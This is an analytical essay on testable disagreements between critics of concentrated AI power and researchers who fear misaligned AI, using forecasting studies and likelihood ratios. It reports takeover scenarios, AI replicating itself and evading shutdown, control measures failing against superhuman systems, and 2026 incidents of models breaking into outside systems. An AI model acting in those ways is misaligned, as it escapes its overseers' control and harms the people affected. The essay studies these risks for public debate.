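# Testable disagreements between critics of concentrated AI power and researchers who fear misaligned AI

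## The two positions and what would count as a test between them

The two main groups of artificial intelligence (AI) critics disagree about where the danger lies. Concentration-focused critics see it in the economic and political power of the companies and people who control the technology. Misalignment-focused researchers worry that capable AI systems will act on goals their makers did not intend. An AI system is misaligned when what it is disposed to do differs from what its developers or users intend. In the worst case these researchers describe, a misaligned system permanently escapes human control.

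The quarrel reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked developers to pause for six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a paper on the harms of language models, and the researchers who wrote it rejected the letter within days. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an "apparent conflict" between people who worry about immediate harms and those who worry about the future risks of powerful systems. Part of the conflict is moral, and part is about standing. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) treats it as a contest over power and resources as much as a debate about AI. But the two groups also disagree about what will happen, and their predictions can be tested against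 events.

### Power in the hands of a few companies

*Artificial Power*, published in 2025 by the AI Now Institute, an independent research organisation that studies the AI industry, is the fullest statement of the case against concentrated AI power. It traces the concentration to around 2012, when it became apparent that developers could improve AI models a great deal by applying more data and computing power to existing methods. A few technology giants already controlled most of both, so newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had to take backing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and the list of leading firms has hardly changed since. It also argues that power moves towards whoever deploys AI. Employers and public agencies use it in hiring, pricing or immigration enforcement on people who cannot opt out, and who can seldom see how the system works or contest the result.

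The institute holds that the harm follows "whether or not the technology even works well", and this remark matters more for a test than anything else in the document. It also argues that the big cloud companies gain from the boom in data centres even if the AI boom fails. So neither a brilliant model nor a useless one would refute the central claim.

The institute made other claims alongside this one that are easier to test. In 2025 it called AI a bubble and wrote that no profit-making uses were "even on the horizon". It also described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as a mythology that suits the companies claiming to build it. Revenue figures and capability tests provide direct evidence about these claims. A reader could reject all of them and still believe that AI gives its owners too much power.

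Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper, had similarly attributed AI's harms to people's actions in 2023. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They listed concentrated power as one of several present harms, according to the news report *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), while the AI Now Institute sees it as closer to being the cause of all the others. Although the four criticized the pause letter, Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them agreeing with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media.

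The critics' position had changed little by autumn 2026, although AI had changed a great deal. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, contributed to a WIRED article that November. In the summary on the institute's *Press* page, she separates real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" and points to risk assessment as an established field with its own standards and methods. This is a narrower claim than "AI safety is a distraction", because she accepts that AI systems can be unsafe and objects to forecasts of extinction that she thinks lack evidence.

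### Systems that escape control

The best-known forecast from the other group is AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and each round speeds up the next. A leading American company automates its own research while a Chinese rival follows close behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, misaligned systems wipe out humanity. In the other, the company slows down in time, and a small committee ends up directing a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability.

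In mid-2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues defended the forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expected the self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years. They said the users of AI who matter most in their scenario are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. If they are right, slow adoption by factories or hospitals makes little difference. The companies can use their models for AI research without outside customers and with little regulation.

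The argument that fast progress leads to catastrophe needs two further ideas, misalignment and instrumental convergence, which New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* sets out briefly. Instrumental convergence means that whatever a system's final goal, it will do better at it with more resources and fewer obstacles, and human beings could be both resources and obstacles. The AI Futures Project adds that monitoring and restriction work while systems are near human level, and are worth having because they buy time. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect these measures to fail against a system much more capable than its overseers, as good passwords fail against a determined national intelligence service.

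In August 2026, several companies having disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, said that people should expect such break-ins. He argued that developers understand little about their systems and have only primitive methods of controlling them, and he wants moratoriums (Democracy Now!, *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*, 2026). The following month Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company does "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about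 50%.

Such numbers deserve less weight than they usually get. Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself offered 10–20%, says that anyone giving a figure like that is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That would require AI to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown, among other things. AI safety experts also disagree among themselves. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 of them, many named a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer found more opposition to that view than expected.

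### The normal technology view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor belong to neither group. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet, and stay under human control. This is the normal technology view. They separate the invention of AI methods, the building of products, and the decision by people and firms to use them, and argue that each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. They therefore expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They consider superintelligence, as it is usually described, an incoherent idea.

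Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the takeover story, as the concentration-focused critics do, but they do not speak for those critics. They think AI will eventually be transformative, and they do not rest their case on a bubble. They do share part of the worry about power, since they expect AI to bring the usual drawbacks of technology in capitalist societies, including inequality. They are useful for testing because, unlike most concentration-focused critics, they publish expectations with a rough timescale. If those expectations prove wrong, that would not refute the AI Now Institute's argument about power.

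Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities even to their expectations. The AI Futures Project complains that it could not get them to commit to a date for transformative AI, and had to guess one from an analogy with the 50 to 100 years between industrialisation and electrification. Later that year, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in a form that is even harder to refute. They argue that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI and that many limits on its power lie outside the systems, so the view holds even if AI begins to improve itself. They call this "a very weak claim" and mean this as a point in its favour. A weak claim is more likely to be true, but it also rules out less, so fewer observations can count against it.

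### Value, emphasis and prediction

Some of the disagreement is about values, including whose harm counts and how much the future should weigh against the present. Mitchell criticised the pause letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She and her co-authors also called longtermism, the view that the interests of far-future people should weigh heavily in present decisions, a dangerous ideology. No measurement will settle whether she is right about that. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the human future, another objection about values that applies whether or not extinction is likely.

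However, differences in values explain less of the dispute than the argument over longtermism suggests. About eight billion people are alive, so if Hubinger's 10% were correct, the expected toll among them alone would be 800 million deaths within a decade. Nobody would need a theory about far-future generations to find that urgent. The weight given to future people becomes decisive only when the probability is very small. Most critics who dismiss the risk do so because they think the 10% figure has no basis, not because they accept it and don't care.

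Differences of emphasis concern what to work on first. Goodman (2026) reports in *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* that Paris Marx, a technology journalist, wants regulation aimed at the harms AI does now instead of possible superintelligence. Someone with the same values and forecasts as Marx could still choose differently, because another group already works on present harms or because a problem that takes a long time to solve needs an early start. Differences of emphasis don't have to divide people into camps. In its *Statement* (2026), the digital-rights group Fight for the Future distrusts everything the companies' leaders say but still takes the danger of their technology seriously.

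Real arguments mix these kinds of disagreement. Marx also describes talk of superintelligence as part science fiction and part delusion, which is a prediction about what AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the AI Futures Project quotes at length, make a clearer prediction that can be tested with a contest. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Kokotajlo and his colleagues see no reason why either skill should be limited to the human level.

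### When an observation tests anything

An observation tests two hypotheses against each other only if one of them made it more likely than the other did. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

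where the prior odds are what someone thought before the observation and the posterior odds are what they should think after it.

Take two rough hypotheses about the years to 2036. According to M, the worst harm from AI comes from systems acting against their makers' intentions. According to C, it comes from what the owners of AI do with systems that obey them. A reader who gives M a 25% chance and C a 75% chance holds odds of 1 to 3. (Other hypotheses exist; leaving them out keeps the arithmetic short, and the probabilities that follow are only for illustration.)

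Suppose that by 2030 the five largest developers own a bigger share of the world's AI computing power than they did in 2026. A critic focused on concentration would have expected this with, say, 90% confidence. The AI Futures Project also expects a few firms to lead. Its scenario has one company in front, and even the hopeful ending leaves a committee in control of a superintelligence. The chance of this observation under M is therefore also about 90%. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3 and no one should change their view.

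Rising concentration is still evidence against a third view, the hope that cheap models anyone can download will spread power widely. It supports both groups over that view without favoring either group over the other. A critic who sees the prediction come true can easily become too confident by forgetting to ask whether the opponent had made it too.

Another possible observation is that, by the end of 2030, some company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only its best human ones. If this has a 50% chance under M and a 5% chance under C, the ratio is 10. Seeing it would move the odds on M from 1:3 to 10:3 and raise the reader's confidence in M from 25% to 77%. If it doesn't happen by then, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and confidence in M falls to about 15%. But a follower of Narayanan and Kapoor, who allow for self-improvement inside the laboratories, might put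 the chance under C at 20%. Seeing it would then give a ratio of 2.5 and raise the reader's confidence only to 45%. Much of the disagreement about what the evidence shows comes from unstated estimates like that 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this approach. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of many past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds because they know the deck. There are no past cases of AI catastrophe and no exact model of it, so in their view the published probabilities are personal judgements that vary wildly. The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less and another quarter at 40% or more, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore it. This reply is fair, though limited. The objection also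 applies more strongly to prior odds than to likelihood ratios. Two people may have no sound basis for saying whether catastrophe is 1% or 30% likely and still agree that a particular event would be several times more likely on one view than on the other.

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) explains that he used to side with critics who called AI a con and a bubble. He changed his mind because their predictions kept failing while those of the people warning of catastrophe kept coming true. This is a sound reason to trust the second group more about what AI will be able to do, but Bregman goes too far, because it is a weaker reason to trust them about the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the years to 2026 was "eerily accurate" about the technology but largely wrong about its social effects, as Kokotajlo himself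 conceded. The critics' failed prediction that the bubble would burst is also little evidence about who gains power when it doesn't.

### Where the predictions part

On three matters the groups expect different things to happen, and likelihood ratios there can be far from 1.

The most obvious testable disagreement is about timelines. The AI Futures Project expected recursive self-improvement within a decade of 2025, with drastic consequences soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades to pass between a capability and its full effect on society. The AI Now Institute has doubted that the end point the industry promises exists. Progress inside AI companies is evidence about the AI Futures Project's forecast, while the decisive evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's is how long new capabilities take to change the world outside those companies. If AI improves quickly in the laboratory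 but changes the economy slowly, each side could cite evidence in its favor.

The source of harm is harder to observe because two explanations can both be true of the same incident. Krueger sees the 2026 break-ins as the natural result of building systems that nobody understands. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at the AI Now Institute, holds the companies responsible because they failed to apply standard cybersecurity protocols. Their expectations about future incidents differ, however. If careless deployment is the cause, there should be fewer such incidents over time at companies that take ordinary precautions. If the cause lies in what training produces, the behaviour should persist despite good precautions and become more serious as models improve.

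The critics and researchers hold more than two views on whether regulation works. The AI Now Institute wants bright-line bans on the most harmful uses, outside evaluation in place of self-assessment, and stronger worker organisation. Its co-executive director Amba Kak argues in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement* (2026) that fines and lawsuits come too late and that rules must reach the business model. Krueger's case for moratoriums takes the same concern further, since no court can compensate anyone for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor expect drastic restrictions to make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, and prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and adapt. Gebru says in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that she expects the rules company leaders ask for to end in regulatory capture, meaning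 rules that benefit the firms they are supposed to restrain.

Groups can support the same policy without agreeing on these forecasts. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA alongside Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence. Testing the forecasts requires checking, after a rule takes effect, whether companies behave differently, whether dangerous incidents become rarer, and whether the largest firms become stronger.

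## What happened when opponents tried to write down their disagreements

Opponents in the argument about AI risk have tried to agree in advance on what would change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who feared an AI catastrophe and 11 who thought one very unlikely. They found many events that they predicted differently, but few that would have changed anyone's estimate of catastrophe by much. In 2025 forecasters from the AI Futures Project looked for testable disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor. The two sides could hardly find a near-term event on which they differed strongly, and by late 2026 one of the things they had agreed on had turned out to be wrong.

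### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 study grew out of a tournament on threats to humanity that the institute had run the year before. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The two groups argued for months, but neither persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the case for AI risk, and others suspected that the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them.

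To find out, the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, it started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

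Through April and May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum and in video calls that paired one sceptic with one concerned participant. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. With the institute's staff, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's view of the larger dispute. The staff turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and gave participants about an hour each for four forecasts that required more care.

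At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Debate explains little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

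Catastrophe meant only human extinction or a collapse of at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a tiny economy. A permanent tyranny that most people survived would not count, whether the ruler was an AI or its owner. So the headline numbers leave out much of what critics of concentrated power fear, and some of what misalignment researchers fear.

In a survey at the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. One concerned participant thought the two groups were making the same kind of calculation from opposite starting points. Sceptics list the steps that must all occur for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. With five steps at 50% each, the first method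 gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second about a 3% chance of survival, and arithmetic alone cannot show which list to start from.

Stalemates like this are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said no one's had and about 41% said it was complicated.

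### How much each crux would explain

Rosenberg and colleagues scored each crux by its value of information, meaning how much uncertainty a person expects the answer to remove. Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question. For someone who gives "yes" a probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero at complete certainty and highest at 50%. The value of a crux is the entropy before the answer minus the expected entropy after it, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

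Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% might see a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, though most people would call this a serious change of mind. None of the cruxes due by 2030 did much better. For the median participant, the best of them would remove 2.4% of the uncertainty in the concerned group and 1.15% among the sceptics.

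The table gives median answers for six of the questions. "Risk" means the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100. Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row aren't always exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
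| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster comes to put the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of the most famous open problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
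| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each group would learn most from hearing that people it already trusted had changed their minds. The sceptics would not change their views if alignment researchers became less worried. One explained that people who think so differently and don't convince him now shouldn't convince him later. Finding out whether the researchers become less worried would be expected to widen the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 10%, because the researchers are likelier to stay worried, which would make the concerned participant more worried and leave the sceptic's view unchanged.

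The question about replication and shutdown would do most to bring the groups together. The institute calculated its effect for all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In the middle pair, the two estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only a little. If they didn't, it would shrink to about 19. Both participants thought the second outcome more likely, so they expected the gap to shrink to about 21.5 points. This reduction is the 5% of the disagreement that the best crux explains, and most of it comes from the concerned participant becoming less worried if evaluators don't find the abilities.

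The numbers were small partly because someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%. The average of her possible future estimates has to equal her present one. Average US growth of 4% a year up to 2030 had no value as a crux for the median member of either group, although commentators often argue about AI's near-term effect on the economy. A legal requirement to test AI systems before release also had no value as a crux. The concerned group's most informative question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The answer was expected to reduce the median member's uncertainty by about 9%, though participants disagreed about whether such growth would make catastrophe more or less likely.

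The participants' conditional answers are weak evidence of what would actually change their minds. Given ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two escalating AI disasters before 2030 would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe to 37%. When the group had an hour to consider nearly the same question, its median answer was 17%, below its initial estimate. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered their estimates because policymakers were paying attention.

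### The critics who were not in the room

The study's sceptics were mostly skilled generalist forecasters. The institute chose them for their low forecasts of extinction, not for their views on corporate power, so the 5% figure does not show how far apart Khlaaf and Hubinger are, for example, or what would bring them closer. Many of the sceptics did not regard themselves as unconcerned. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

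A few of the questions came close to this dispute. When participants estimated the chance that human misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100, the sceptics gave a higher median than the concerned (4% against 2%), reversing the usual order. For extinction deliberately caused by an AI, the median was 0.02% among the sceptics and 12% among the concerned. The sceptics were therefore relatively more worried about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself, which is roughly how critics of concentrated AI power rank the risks. The similarity is limited, because the misuse question covered terrorists as well as employers and governments.

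Another question was whether technology and communications companies would make up more than 70% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 2030. The median probability was 20% among forecasters worried about misaligned AI and 1% among the sceptics. This was one of the few questions these forecasters were asked about economic concentration.

The groups also agreed more about the distant future than their headline estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. They disagreed about timing, with the median concerned participant expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping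 the future by 2045 and the median sceptic by 2450.

### A search for near-term disagreement

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. The attendees included Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term points on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and their colleague Eli Lifland revised it with Narayanan and Kapoor until all of them were willing to sign it. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

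The two teams could agree about the next few years because they disagree about what happens after strong AGI arrives. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Before then, both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology. When it automates one part of research, for example, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up only moderately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade.

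This concession is more useful than most of the shared forecasts because it shows how the normal technology view could be wrong, which their later guide had made hard to find. The two teams disagree about whether the threshold is near. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI cannot be built in a laboratory, because it would require a long process of feedback from the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

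The two teams also agreed on much of policy. Both hold that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, so today's systems should have no autonomous control over data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine systems during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to hire people who understand the technology and to watch for any company making rapid progress in secret. They still disagree about methods of control other than alignment. Kokotajlo's team expects all of them to fail as systems become superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in them.

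The AI Now Institute could agree with some of this, since it also wants outside evaluation in place of companies' own assessments. It would find it harder to accept the teams' shared view that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it objects that employers and public agencies are already using AI on people who cannot refuse. Nothing on the joint list deals with who owns the systems, so two groups that disagree completely about superintelligence could broadly agree on policy without addressing the issue that concentration-focused critics care about most.

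### Scoring the shared expectations

The essay's forecasts for 2027 to 2029 can already be partly scored. Many of the figures needed come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| What both teams expected | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may match or beat human experts on all the tests that developers cited for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 | 2027 or 2028 | On course. On FrontierMath, a comparably hard mathematics test, Todd reports a rise from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 |
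| AI will be mostly a tool, unable to work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Under strain, though nobody defined "long". By April 2026 the best models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people three hours |
| AI may still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Compatible with any result |
| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Start of 2029 | Open |
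| People will still do most jobs and the world will look much as it did in 2025 | Early 2029 | Holding. Todd finds no large effect on output or employment |
| AI will not discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Wrong for mathematics and theoretical computer science |

Several of these barely count as forecasts. The two teams wrote that it was "possible" for AI to master every benchmark and that none of them would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't book a flight. Almost any future would fit both statements, which helps explain how people with such different views managed to agree. It also means the teams deserve little credit for the benchmark forecast being on course.

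In the last row, unlike the others, the teams made a definite prediction. They expected that by early 2029 "AIs will not be able to independently discover new science". In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which a mathematics foundation had offered a million dollars each, though formal validation could take several years. Todd recounts that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. That month OpenAI's AI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems that much of theoretical computer science had relied on. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude, and computer checks confirmed it.

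The Riemann proof is not the clearest case of independent discovery, because Alpöge guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Anthropic's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case, since the company reports that one of its internal models found the core algorithm with no human input. People still chose the problem, so someone who thinks that independent discovery includes choosing the question could argue that the forecast still holds. That reading is strained, because a doctoral student gets the credit for solving a problem even when a supervisor suggested it.

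A better defence is that mathematics is a special case, because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or waiting, and a computer can check each step. It is still unknown whether AI can make discoveries of the same size in chemistry or medicine, and the two teams could still be proved right about those fields by 2029.

### Which side a shared mistake should move

If a forecast that both teams made fails, the failure still favours the team that had thought it more likely. Kokotajlo's team wrote that they agreed with the expectations for 2029 "only barely", while Narayanan and Kapoor agreed because they did not expect strong AGI any time soon.

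Neither team gave a probability for the statement about science. Suppose Kokotajlo and his colleagues would have given a 30% chance that AI would make independent discoveries before 2029, and Narayanan and Kapoor 10%. Both teams would have expected this not to happen, but if it did, it would change a reader's view a lot. The likelihood ratio would be 3, so a reader who had thought the normal technology view three times as likely as the AI Futures Project's would now think them equally likely.

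There are two reasons to change one's view less than this. The first is that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on the need for real-world feedback. Mathematics needs it least of any field, so they can say that AI broke through where their theory predicts the fewest barriers. That explanation is reasonable, though they would deserve more credit if they had made the exception in advance. The second is that their main thesis concerns how fast AI changes society, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has not led any hospital to adopt AI.

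Readers should also shift some of their belief from the normal technology view to possibilities that neither team emphasised. It is odd for an AI to prove theorems beyond any living mathematician and still be too unreliable to book a flight. Kokotajlo's team would expect AI to become reliable at such errands within a decade at most. If it doesn't, mathematical ability will have been a poor guide to general ability, and the reader who moved to even odds will have to move back.

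Participants in the 2023 study had considered almost exactly this event. They forecast whether AI would solve the Collatz conjecture (a famous puzzle about whole numbers), one of the Millennium problems or one of the problems that the mathematician David Hilbert listed in 1900. The concerned group gave it a 10% chance by 2030 and the sceptics 20%. Taken literally, those figures give a likelihood ratio of one half, in favour of the sceptics. The forecasts were ten-minute guesses, so the difference between them isn't reliable. But they count against the idea that people who fear AI had seen these breakthroughs coming and their opponents hadn't.

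The typical member of each group also expected the answer to have little bearing on the risk of catastrophe. The median sceptic's estimate would go from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would be slightly less worried if AI solved such a problem than if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues did not collect detailed reasons for these quick forecasts, which participants made before anyone knew the result. Individuals differed, but a reader who now feels that the Riemann proof must make extinction far more likely has reason to ask why the typical participant on either side did not expect to react that way.

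For the dispute over concentrated power, the ratio is close to 1 because a machine that can do original mathematics fits both views. Those who think AI's worst harm comes from its owners can say it gives those owners something more valuable to control, and those who think the worst harm comes from systems acting against their makers' intentions can say it is a more capable system to lose control of. The results do undermine the AI Now Institute's side claim that artificial general intelligence is a mythology. They don't establish that it will arrive, but they make it much harder to describe the attempt to build it as a story told to investors.

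### Who forecast 2026 best

The shared mistake about science was part of a wider pattern. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but a forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

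Some forecasts were far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, and the median answer was about 2054. Todd, who had argued that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, also did badly on this question, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

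AI 2027 does well in the comparison. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which has its leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Yet these results test only the least controversial part of the scenario, because its drastic events come after that date. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output or employment by now. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this combination of fast progress in the technology and slow effects elsewhere, but Kokotajlo's team also expects it before strong AGI.

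Todd is assessing his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and he has a public position to defend, although he judges himself harshly. Many of the formal forecasts come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public that he joined in August 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a different set of forecasts, which underestimated progress less. The median prediction for 2025 was about right on FrontierMath and on a test of AI research engineering, fairly close on two other tests, and badly low only on a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is therefore too strong for 2025, though it fits 2026 better.

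The institute's follow-up to its 2022 tournament supports Todd's point about the superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers the forecasts of 169 people, found that superforecasters and domain experts had been about equally accurate across all subjects, from climate to nuclear war. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than participants had predicted, and that superforecasters were furthest off.

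Nine of the 11 sceptics in the 2023 study were superforecasters from that tournament. Their record is a reason to discount what they say about how fast AI will progress. It is a weaker reason to discount their 0.12% estimate, which rested largely on views that benchmark scores have no bearing on. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be difficult, doubted that AI would want to, and believed people would respond to danger in time.

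Speed does matter to the sceptics' estimates in one way, because they placed much of the danger in what they thought was a distant future. The median sceptic put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the following century, while the concerned group put it at 35% and only 3%. If AI is arriving decades earlier than the sceptics assumed, and the danger arrives with it, then by their own reasoning some of that 12% belongs in this century. Those bad outcomes include misuse by people as well as misaligned systems, so the correction would increase concern about both.

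## Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. The AI Futures Project expects this help to compound until the models do the research by themselves, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits outside the laboratory to hold it back. In November 2026 an outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. This is good evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. The published data are not yet enough to tell whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

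### The loop and what could slow it

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three steps. A more capable model does more research work. That work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on the computing power available for experiments. The larger effort then produces a still more capable model. If all three steps are strong, each round takes less time than the last, even when the company's computing power stays the same. If any step is weak, AI still speeds up research, but the speed-up levels off.

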